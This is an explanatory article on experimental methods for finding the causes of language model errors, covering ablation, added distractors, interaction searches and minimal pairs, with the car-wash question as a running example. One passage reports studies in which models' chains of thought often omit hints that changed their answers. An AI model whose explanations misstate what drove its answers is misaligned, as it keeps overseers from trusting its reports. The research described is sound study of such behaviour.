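# Experiments that identify the causes of language model errors, and tests of the defences built on them

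## What it means to say that a feature causes an error

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and all sometimes give wrong answers. Researchers often explain a wrong answer by pointing to a feature of the input, which is a property that one could change on its own, such as an irrelevant sentence or an opinion the user has stated. Developers then build defences based on that explanation. A filter that removes irrelevant sentences should help if those sentences cause errors, but it will do nothing if they merely tend to appear in problems that are hard anyway. Researchers usually need an experiment to tell these cases apart.

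### Errors and error rates

A language model receives a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A selection rule picks a token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The selection usually involves chance, so the same prompt can yield different answers, each of which is called a sample. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) scores each sample with an error indicator, which equals 1 if the answer falls outside the set of acceptable answers and 0 otherwise. A model's error rate is the average of this indicator over many questions, called items, and over repeated samples for each item.

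Repeated samples matter even for the strongest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related tasks, and drew six answers to each prompt. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting all four tasks in a family right, four times each, averaged 85.8%. If a model with 97% accuracy erred equally often and independently on every prompt, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The failures must therefore cluster on particular prompts, so a difference in results between two sets of prompts can reflect that clustering instead of the feature under study.

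### Observing a feature and setting it

The observation that errors are more common on prompts with some feature concerns P(error | feature), the probability of an error among prompts that happen to have the feature. A causal claim concerns P(error | do(feature)), the probability of an error when someone deliberately adds the feature and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. Pearl (2013) illustrates the difference with a barometer in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first published in 1994. A low reading is evidence of a coming storm, but a person who forces the needle down learns nothing about the weather. A deliberate change of this kind is called an intervention, and it is informative about a feature's effect because it separates the feature from whatever normally accompanies it.

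Boman applies the idea to language models and defines the effect of an intervention as a difference between two expected errors:

effect = E[error at baseline] − E[error under the intervention]

Here E is the average over items and, where the model samples at random, over repeated samples. A positive effect means the intervention reduced errors. Adding something harmful to a prompt has a negative effect under this convention, although many papers report only the size of the loss.

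An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two probabilities can be. A test contains 100 short questions and 100 long ones. A model errs on 10% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, whatever their length.

| Invented example | Short questions | Long questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 (8 errors) | 20 (2 errors) |
| Hard | 20 (12 errors) | 80 (48 errors) |
| Error rate | 20% | 50% |

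To test whether length causes the errors, as the bottom row alone suggests, a researcher pads each of the 100 short questions with meaningless filler until it is as long as the long ones. The model now gets 21 wrong instead of 20. For these questions, the added length lowers accuracy by one percentage point, compared with the thirty suggested by the observed comparison. Difficulty is the confounder, meaning that it varies with length and could itself explain the errors. A defence that shortened prompts without making the problems easier would prevent almost no errors.

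In the padding experiment, real models sometimes lose much of their accuracy and sometimes lose almost none. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, ran it on models from 2023 and 2024, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, among other tasks. When they extended the questions to 30,000 tokens with unrelated essays, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell by 24.2%, even though the model could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word. When they inserted 30,000 tokens of blank space instead, GPT-4o's MMLU score fell by one point. The fillers differ, so the two figures don't compare the models fairly, but they show why nobody can infer the effect of length from a table of test scores.

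Question difficulty also confounded a dispute over whether reasoning models answer better when they first write longer chains of thought. Harder questions tend to draw both longer chains and more errors. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared chains only with others for the same question, using 16 chains per question from each of ten models. In most of the models, shorter chains were still associated with correct answers. This comparison controls for difficulty, but it is still observational, and an early mistake may make a chain both longer and more likely to end in a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues therefore also edited chains that had led to wrong answers. Removing the abandoned lines of reasoning raised accuracy substantially, which is much better evidence that these dead ends themselves contributed to the errors.

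### Pairing, randomisation and noise

A researcher can test whether a feature causes an error by asking a model the same question with and without the feature. This method, called pairing, works because a model carries nothing over between separate calls. It allows a better comparison than a medical trial, where no patient can both take a drug and not take it, so doctors assign patients to groups at random and rely on the groups being alike on average.

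*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with and without an added irrelevant passage that left the answer unchanged. The passage was typically 37 words long, and each model attempted every version five times. Without the passage, models solved one problem 98.7% of the time and another 0.3% of the time. Because every problem appeared in both conditions, these differences in difficulty could not distort the comparison. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

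Randomisation remains useful when a researcher must choose among several ways to set a feature. For example, an experimenter who plants a hint towards a wrong answer must choose which wrong answer to hint at. If they always chose the most tempting one, they would attribute to the hint errors that the model was likely to make anyway. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), an experiment with hints in multiple-choice questions, avoided this by drawing the hinted option at random from the three incorrect ones.

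Chance also limits how small an effect an experiment can detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance in a model's score into the part that comes from sampling different answers to the same question and the part that comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over more samples per question reduces the first part. Pairing, which compares two models question by question, reduces the second, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test if the analysis treats their scores as unrelated. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together lower this threshold to 2 to 4 points. The same reasoning applies to one model tested under two conditions, so a three-point difference from a single run on a couple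 of hundred questions is weak evidence.

Pairing still leaves one confounder, because any edit to a text also changes its wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that swapping a patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers to medical questions, while paraphrasing alone changed 14.1%.

### Sensitivity and root causes

Even a clean experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the word "cause" suggests. Boman, whose paper defines terms but reports no experiments, warns that a non-zero effect shows that the model is sensitive to the intervention but does not identify a unique root cause. The parts of a model interact, and a change early in the process alters everything after it. Deleting an irrelevant sentence and adding an instruction to check the arithmetic might each correct the same wrong answer, in which case both interventions would have positive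 effects.

In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) show that the step a model does worst on may not be the root cause of its errors. They broke ten tasks involving images and video into 46 smaller steps and, for each step, put the correct answer, a wrong answer or nothing into the prompt. In one task, supplying the correct answer to a single early step raised accuracy on the final question from 27% to 65%, even though the model did worse on another step when working by itself. Across the benchmark, the weakest step was rarely the one where supplying the correct answer helped most.

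The size of an effect also depends on the state of everything else. Hu and colleagues therefore give each step two scores. The first measures how necessary the step is, as the share of successes lost when only that step gets worse and all the others stay correct. The second measures how far the step suffices, as the share of failures recovered when the researchers correct only that step and leave the others as they were. A step can score high on one and low on the other. Interventions can also have unintended effects. On the tasks that called for high-level reasoning, supplying wrong intermediate answers improved the results of 10 of the 12 models, apparently because even a false answer can guide the reasoning that follows.

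### Why test scores and explanations fall short

Experiments of this kind take work, and two easier sources of evidence are often available: patterns in existing test results and the model's explanation of its answer.

The problem with test results became clear in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences for two widely used datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and often relied on habits such as using "nobody" or "never" to produce a contradiction. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called the resulting patterns annotation artefacts and trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. It found the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, whereas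 always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. The best of the three full models they tested, which saw both sentences, scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the full models also relied on the artefacts, but it is still a correlation, since items without artefacts may be harder in other ways.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested models on items written so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge", though the words are identical. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples supported the assumption and 261 contradicted it, so a model could do well by adopting it. Four models with high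 scores on the ordinary test were almost always right on items where the shortcut works, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where it fails, compared with 50% for guessing. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a more recent model, scores 98.9% where the shortcut works and 42.3% where it fails.

Newer datasets still contain artefacts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the answer options alone, without the image or the question, scored 51% on MMMU Pro, a test with ten options per question. Such a score proves that the data contain a shortcut, but it does not show that another model uses it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also cautions that a model can succeed without the question by legitimate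 means as well as by shortcuts.

Experimenters can test a model's explanation by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, selected the cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with more explicit hints and found mentions in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% by model and 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young attributes the increase to the more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as a mention. A model's rate can evidently change between experiments, but both experiments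 found many answers whose explanations left out the hint that had influenced them, and a reader with only the explanations could not have identified those answers.

### Where researchers intervene

Researchers can make their changes in three places. The most accessible is the input, because anyone who can send a prompt can delete a sentence from it or alter a number and measure how the error rate changes. These edits show which features a model is sensitive to, but reveal little about how the computation goes wrong.

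To test whether a feature inside the model causes an error, researchers change the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. They can set an activation to zero or replace it with its value from another run, a technique called activation patching. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only if the developer publishes the weights.

The third place is a step in an agent's run. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching the web or running code, and a mistake at one step can spoil all the later ones. The researcher changes one step in the record of the run and lets the agent continue from there.

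## Removing text from the prompt and adding irrelevant text

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

The short distance is the most obvious possible cause of the error. A researcher can test this by removing the distance from the prompt, or blanking it out, and measuring how the answer changes. This kind of intervention is called an ablation. In the opposite experiment, the researcher adds a distractor, which is text irrelevant to the correct answer, and measures how many more errors the model makes.

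### Replacing a phrase and rescoring the answer

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the ablation on seven models with published weights, using a prompt about a car wash 100 metres away. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a span of text. Li and colleagues chose the distance ("just 100m away from my home") and the goal ("get my car washed"), which implies that the car must come along.
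2. Replace the span. A mask puts a blank in its place. Neutral wording is vaguer, such as "not far from my home" for the distance and "take care of something" for the goal. Contradicting wording has the opposite implication: "100km away from my home" for the distance and, for the goal, "buy a coffee", which removes the need for the car.
3. Recompute the log-odds score, log p(walk) − log p(drive). A positive score favours walking. The effect of the replacement is the new score minus the old one.
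4. Repeat this for six phrasings of the question and average the effects.

The researchers compute the score by appending a fixed marker for the final answer and reading the probability of each of the two words. Because the model writes nothing, the score has no sampling noise, and it can show shifts too small to change the answer. However, the model cannot reason in writing first, which it might do in ordinary use.

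Six of the seven models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in every phrasing, with average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. A score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive", and 13.8 means it is about a million times as probable. GPT-OSS-120B gave "drive" the higher probability, with an average score of −2.4.

Changing the distance moved all seven models towards driving, whichever replacement the researchers used. Changing the goal mostly had smaller effects, in inconsistent directions. A model that relied on the goal should have moved firmly towards walking when the errand became buying a coffee. The distance therefore appears to affect the answers more than the goal does, though the ratio of the two effects varies with the replacement.

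| Distance effect ÷ goal effect | Mask | Neutral wording | Contradicting wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.1 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.1 | 18.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.8 | 6.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.5 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3 | 2.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

For the six models that failed the question, the ratio of the distance's effect to the goal's effect ranges from 8.7 to 38 with contradicting wording, but from 1.2 to 19 with neutral wording. For GPT-OSS-120B, the goal has twice the effect of the distance when the wording is neutral, which reverses the result. The models also rank differently, with Qwen3-14B depending most on the distance in the tests with masks and Qwen3-8B in the tests with contradicting phrases.

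One reason is that the replacements differ in strength. "Not far from my home" still suggests a short walk, while 100 km rules out walking for almost any errand. The ratio is also unstable because its denominator, the goal effect, is often small. Li and colleagues therefore treat the ablation as a qualitative result and base their conclusions on experiments that vary only the number of metres in the sentence.

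### How models react to damaged text

Deleting text from a prompt removes information and leaves a text unlike those the model has learned from. Researchers encountered both problems well before today's models existed.

A common measure of a word's importance, leave-one-out, is the drop in the model's confidence when that word goes missing:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

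Here x is the input, y is the model's original prediction and f is the probability it assigns to y. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a fast approximation of this measure to repeatedly delete the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. Questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, shrank to 2.3 words on average, although the researchers had expected the important words to survive. One question, about what Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on, ended up as the single word "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People who saw the shortened questions scored 31.7 out of 100, compared with 80.6 for people who saw the originals.

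An unchanged answer is weak evidence that the deleted words were irrelevant, because a model may answer confidently even when the question no longer makes sense. The importance scores were also unstable. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, deleting one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

A changed answer can also mislead. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new classifiers on images altered in the same way, accuracy recovered to 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the original classifier had failed mainly because the altered images differed from those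 it was trained on.

Retraining after removal separates the two effects, but the retrained model is no longer the one whose errors need explaining, and it may learn to use features that the original did not. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in the resulting scores, connected with how blurry an importance map is. Retraining a large language model for each deleted phrase is infeasible, but researchers can instead try several replacements and rely only on findings that hold for all of them. In the car wash experiment, the distance effect has the same direction with every replacement, but its size relative to the goal effect varies.

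### Two cues that cause the same error

Deleting text from a prompt can fail to reveal a cause, even when the remaining text reads naturally. Suppose a prompt contains two cues in favour of walking: the short distance and a remark that it is a lovely day for a stroll. The table below uses invented data, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

| Cues in the prompt | If either cue is enough | If both are needed |
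|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Distance only | 1 | 0 |
| Weather only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If either cue alone is enough to cause the error, deleting only the distance or only the weather from the full prompt changes nothing, because the remaining cue still produces the error. A researcher who tests one deletion at a time would conclude that neither cue matters, although removing both would correct the answer. Hooker and colleagues note that their own method has the same limitation, because accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set has been removed.

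Li and Harrison (2021), in *Error Causal inference for Multi-Fusion models*, dealt with this by testing combinations of inputs. Their image-captioning model had three inputs: a requested style, a set of text descriptions of the image and a set of visual features. They zeroed out every combination and identified an input as the cause if the caption never improved while that input remained. This test found a single cause for 1,719 of 4,908 poor captions and no single cause for the rest, about two thirds. Changing the identified input then raised the score of 77% to 89% of the 1,719 captions, depending on the input. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because they kept the best result from several changes and did not compare it with changing an input that the test had not identified.

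Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer a systematic way to divide responsibility. Imagine adding the parts of a prompt one by one, in random order, and recording how much the outcome changes when a given part arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, S runs over every set of parts that leaves out part i, and v(S) is the outcome when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

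In the example where either cue is enough to cause the error, the distance contributes 1 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is ½. The weather also gets ½, and together they account for the whole error. Shapley values thus reveal the causes that single deletions missed. But each cue also gets ½ when both are needed, because the distance then contributes 0 when added first and 1 when added second. The values therefore don't show whether a developer must remove both cues, as in the first case, or only one, as in the second.

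An interaction term can tell the cases apart. It measures how far the joint effect of two cues departs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = v(both) − v(distance only) − v(weather only) + v(neither)

It equals −1 when either cue alone is enough, meaning the cues are redundant, and +1 when both are needed, meaning they are synergistic.

### Searching for interactions in a long prompt

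Each part of a prompt can be kept or removed, so a prompt with n parts has 2ⁿ possible versions, which is over a million for twenty sentences. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that earlier methods of finding interactions between parts could handle only about 20 parts. Their method handles around 1,000. It relies on the observation that a few interactions, each among a few parts, usually account for most of a model's behaviour.

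SPEX masks many different combinations of parts and records one number for each. In a classification task, the number is the model's raw score for a class. For free text, it reflects how probable the original answer remains. The method then describes these outputs as a sum:

f(m) = Σ_k (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

In this formula, m records which parts of the prompt are present, k stands for a group of parts, and ⟨m,k⟩ is the number of parts in the group that are present. The formula adds each group's coefficient F(k) when that number is even and subtracts it when the number is odd. In the example with two cues, each single cue has a coefficient of −¼ whether either cue is enough or both are needed. The coefficient for the pair is −¼ in the first case and +¼ in the second, so it distinguishes the two cases, which Shapley values do not.

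Since most coefficients are close to zero, SPEX only has to find the few large ones. It designs the masks with an error-correcting code, a method for recovering messages sent over a noisy channel. It can then use the pattern of outputs to identify the groups with large coefficients, without testing each group separately.

Kang and colleagues checked the result by predicting the model's output under new random masks. Their sum predicted the output up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately, such as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. In a 128-sentence example from HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

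This method needs about 20,000 calls to the model for a prompt with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces that number roughly tenfold by using another regularity. When a group of parts has a large coefficient, the groups formed by dropping one member usually do too. In two test tasks, this held for over 80% of such subgroups. Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, are good at learning such nested patterns. ProxySPEX therefore masks parts at random, trains the trees to predict the model's output, and extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe a prompt in the tasks tested. The trees do worse where the interactions are not nested.

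In one example, Kang and colleagues examined an error that GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, made on an altered version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma. In their version, the runaway trolley heads away from the five people on the track, so pulling the lever is pointless. Yet 92.1% of the time, the model rejected the statement that one should not pull it. SHAP assigned the most harm to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original dilemma, which these words call to mind.

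That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from incomplete prompts. Both methods mask about half of the parts on average, and a model may respond differently to such fragments than to the full question. A direct test would be to reword the full question without those four words and check whether the error disappears. The search is most useful for choosing which experiments to run next.

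### Adding text that should not matter

Adding text avoids much of this difficulty, because the original question stays whole and the added text can be ordinary sentences. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to grade-school arithmetic problems and found that accuracy fell dramatically under the leading prompting methods of the time. The drop was smaller when they told the model to ignore irrelevant information, or when they sampled several solutions and took the most common answer.

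The no-op condition of *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) makes the same test harder by adding a statement that seems relevant to the calculation but does not change the answer. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled the irrelevant material more precisely. They generated arithmetic problems from graphs of connected quantities and inserted an exact number of irrelevant quantities into each graph. The irrelevant quantities affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic within those steps.

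Akimitsu's experiment with economics problems showed that irrelevant text also distracts later models. The passages in that experiment were so short that their length can hardly explain the errors. A researcher who adds thousands of words, however, has to find out whether the content or the length is responsible.

### Separating content from length

Du and colleagues, whose experiments with essays and blank space were described earlier, also masked every filler token so that the model could not attend to it, but numbered the positions as if the filler were still there. Accuracy still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, and they concluded that length alone reduces accuracy.

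*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) challenges that conclusion with a task in which the model must find a number. One sentence in the prompt states a secret code, such as the code of the river, and the prompt ends by asking for it. Liu surrounded that sentence with filler of a fixed length, which was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made of statements in the same format about other codes. Liu tested five small open models, each with at most 3 billion parameters.

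Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Four of the models kept 97% to 100% accuracy, one of them with up to 32,000 tokens of filler. When Liu masked the same filler in the way Du and colleagues had, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 points. Masking has the same problem as unnatural deletion. It leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which does not occur in training, so the drop does not measure the effect of length.

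Adding blank space is also a poor way to test the effect of length. In Du and colleagues' tests, 30,000 blank tokens raised a Gemini model's score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, by 6.2 points, but lowered Claude 3.5's score on MMLU from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude was probably failing to return usable answers.

In Liu's experiment, the accuracy of one model fell to between 11% and 21% when the prompt contained 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of the competing statements. Almost all of the loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same river. These contradict the original, and nothing in the prompt indicates which is right, so they are not irrelevant text. Statements about other keys, which are true distractors, had very little effect. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the loss.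 The results are informative about contradictory documents, and they show that these small models can ignore irrelevant ones when they only have to look something up.

The evidence is less conclusive for questions that require knowledge or reasoning. On MMLU, Liu tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters at 4,096 tokens. It scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with the same text masked and 36.0% with blank space. Neutral text again lowered the score least, but Liu did not test it on MMLU at greater lengths. These results therefore do not overturn the loss that Du and colleagues measured with essays, which either the essays' content or their length could explain.

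In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) put several problems in each prompt and ask the model to answer only one, the target. They vary the number of other problems, or distractors, separately from their similarity to the target. One condition adds distractors, and another keeps the number fixed but makes them more similar to the target, for instance by giving arithmetic problems the same topic but a different operation.

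Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters remained fairly accurate when the prompt contained a moderate number of extra arithmetic problems or chains of facts. They did worse on analogies, where each extra problem illustrates another rule that they might apply by mistake. Making the extra text more similar to the relevant text lowered accuracy on arithmetic and especially on analogies, but not on chains of facts, where the names in the question identify the right chain. Similarity evidently lowers accuracy when it makes the extra text hard to distinguish from the text the model needs.

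Added text that resembles the prompt can even help the model. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which mainly investigates how distractors act inside the model, gives a small example with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". Adding "Computers are useful" in front lowers the raw score of "Berlin" by 1.1, whereas adding "The capital of France is Paris" raises it by 1.8, apparently because that sentence demonstrates the task.

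Some of the largest drops in accuracy in Gupta and colleagues' benchmark occurred without any added text. Shuffling the sentences within each arithmetic problem lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 76.3%, and shuffling them across all the problems in the prompt lowered it to 55.1%. Much of the harm in a long, messy prompt may therefore come from relevant facts being scattered, which filtering out irrelevant sentences would not fix.

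### Reasoning models and distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested whether seven models that write out long chains of thought before answering can ignore irrelevant text. They ran each of 11 datasets under four conditions: no distractor, a random document, a random chat history, and text that a language model had written to resemble the question. They filtered out distractors that might help with the answer. The table gives some scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested.

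| Task | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| MultihopRAG (questions over several documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench retail (customer service with tools) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

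The effects differ greatly between tasks. AIME has only 30 problems, so a six-point loss is about two problems and could be noise. On questions over several documents, random text did little harm but similar text did severe harm, presumably because the model must decide which documents to rely on. A random chat history was especially harmful in customer service, where the task itself is a conversation. These results fit the finding that text does the most harm when a model can mistake it for part of the task, although unrelated text can also do harm, as it did on GPQA.

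Two of the paper's statements need correcting. Lee and colleagues say that random distractors lowered the BBQ score from 94.0% to 60.5%, but in their results the 60.5% came with the similar text. They also report a drop of up to 80%. This figure is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and uses the harmonic mean of 11 scores. The harmonic mean gives great weight to the lowest score, so the drop is mostly due to TauBench retail, where the model fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the drop is about 45%, which is still severe.

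Lee and colleagues gave reasoning models a retriever, a calculator and a multi-step planning procedure. These agents did better than the plain models on clean prompts but worse than them on prompts with distractors. They attribute the worse results to agents treating retrieved text as reliable and carrying mistaken ideas from one step into the next.

They also found that, in the presence of distractors, accuracy declined as the chains of thought grew longer, though question difficulty may again be the confounder. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence that distractors lengthen the reasoning, because the experimenters controlled the number of distractors. When they increased it from one sentence to four, the average chain grew from 2,558 to 3,181 words, and 89% of the additional words were in sentences that mentioned a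 distractor.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that models trained to reason mention irrelevant objects in an image more often than the models they were built from, and that these mentions are much more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. This doesn't establish that the mentions cause the errors, since a model may turn to irrelevant objects because it is already stuck. Experimenters could test this by deleting the sentences that mention those objects from the model's reasoning and letting it continue, as Feng, Kempe and colleagues did with abandoned lines of reasoning.

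## Changing one fact and checking whether the answer changes

A model may recommend driving to the car wash because the car has to be there, or because it recommends driving whenever a question mentions a car. In February 2026, Wunderlich put the original question to 53 models for *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, and 11 answered correctly on the first try. One of the 11, Perplexity's Sonar, gave the reason that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving. In ten further runs, Sonar gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

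A second question, about someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, helps distinguish the two explanations. That person doesn't need the car, so walking is the better choice. A model that takes the constraint into account should change its answer, whereas one that always favours driving will not. Two prompts like these, where one small edit reverses the correct answer, are called a minimal pair. Both are ordinary questions with known answers, unlike a prompt with a phrase blanked out.

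### Contrast sets and edited reviews

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat". Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, adapted the idea to test data. They recommended that dataset builders make small edits by hand to some of their test items, usually changing the correct answer. The edited versions of an item form a contrast set. Small edits leave most of the item's annotation artefacts in place, so a model that relies on those artefacts will tend to repeat its old answer.

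For example, the researchers changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency". The phrase beginning with "with" describes "talks" in the first sentence and "demanded" in the second, so a parser (a program that analyses grammatical structure) should attach it to a different word in each.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. They measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model answers the original and every edited version correctly. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, the model's score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited items, and it was consistent on 39% of the sets. A parser tested on which word a phrase attaches to was consistent on only 17.3%, so it almost always attached the phrase to the same word, whatever the phrase said.

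To check whether the edited items were simply harder, Gardner and colleagues answered samples from four of the datasets themselves. None of them answered items they had written. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. Failing a contrast set is therefore good evidence that a model has not learned the intended skill, but passing is weaker evidence that it has, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

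In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, without making unnecessary changes. A neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones, where guessing would give about 50%. A network trained on the edited reviews classified 89.1% of those correctly but only 62.5% of the originals, so the edited reviews evidently contained patterns of their own.

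Reversing the sentiment of a review usually takes several changes, and people choose different ones. When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. Such edits show that a classifier relies on the wrong things, but they do not isolate a single feature. The two prompts should differ in only one fact to do that.

### Varying the distance to the car wash

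Li and colleagues studied questions in which an unstated constraint, such as the need to bring the car, overrules an obvious cue, such as a short distance. Their ablation had suggested that the distance influences the answer more than the goal does. To measure the distance's influence without replacing any phrases, they varied only the distance and recorded how the answer changed.

1. They asked the car wash question at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. Driving is correct at all of them.
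2. They asked about a trip to a coffee shop at the same distances. Here nothing has to come along, so walking makes sense when the shop is near and driving when it is far.
3. For each distance, they computed the same log-odds score as in the ablation, which is positive when the model favours walking, and averaged it over five phrasings.
4. They compared the two resulting curves.

If the constraint governs the decision, the score for the car wash should be negative at every distance, and the curve should be flat because the distance no longer matters. If the constraint is only one influence among others, the car wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee shop curve but lie lower:

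s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is the shift that the constraint causes, which should be negative.

| Model | Coffee shop score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | First tested distance favouring driving to the car wash | Correlation of the curves | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 1 km | 0.97 | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 200 m | 0.97 | −4.9 |
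| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 500 m | 0.80 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 2 km | 0.96 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 1 km | 0.96 | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3 km | 0.94 | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m | 0.92 | −2.5 |

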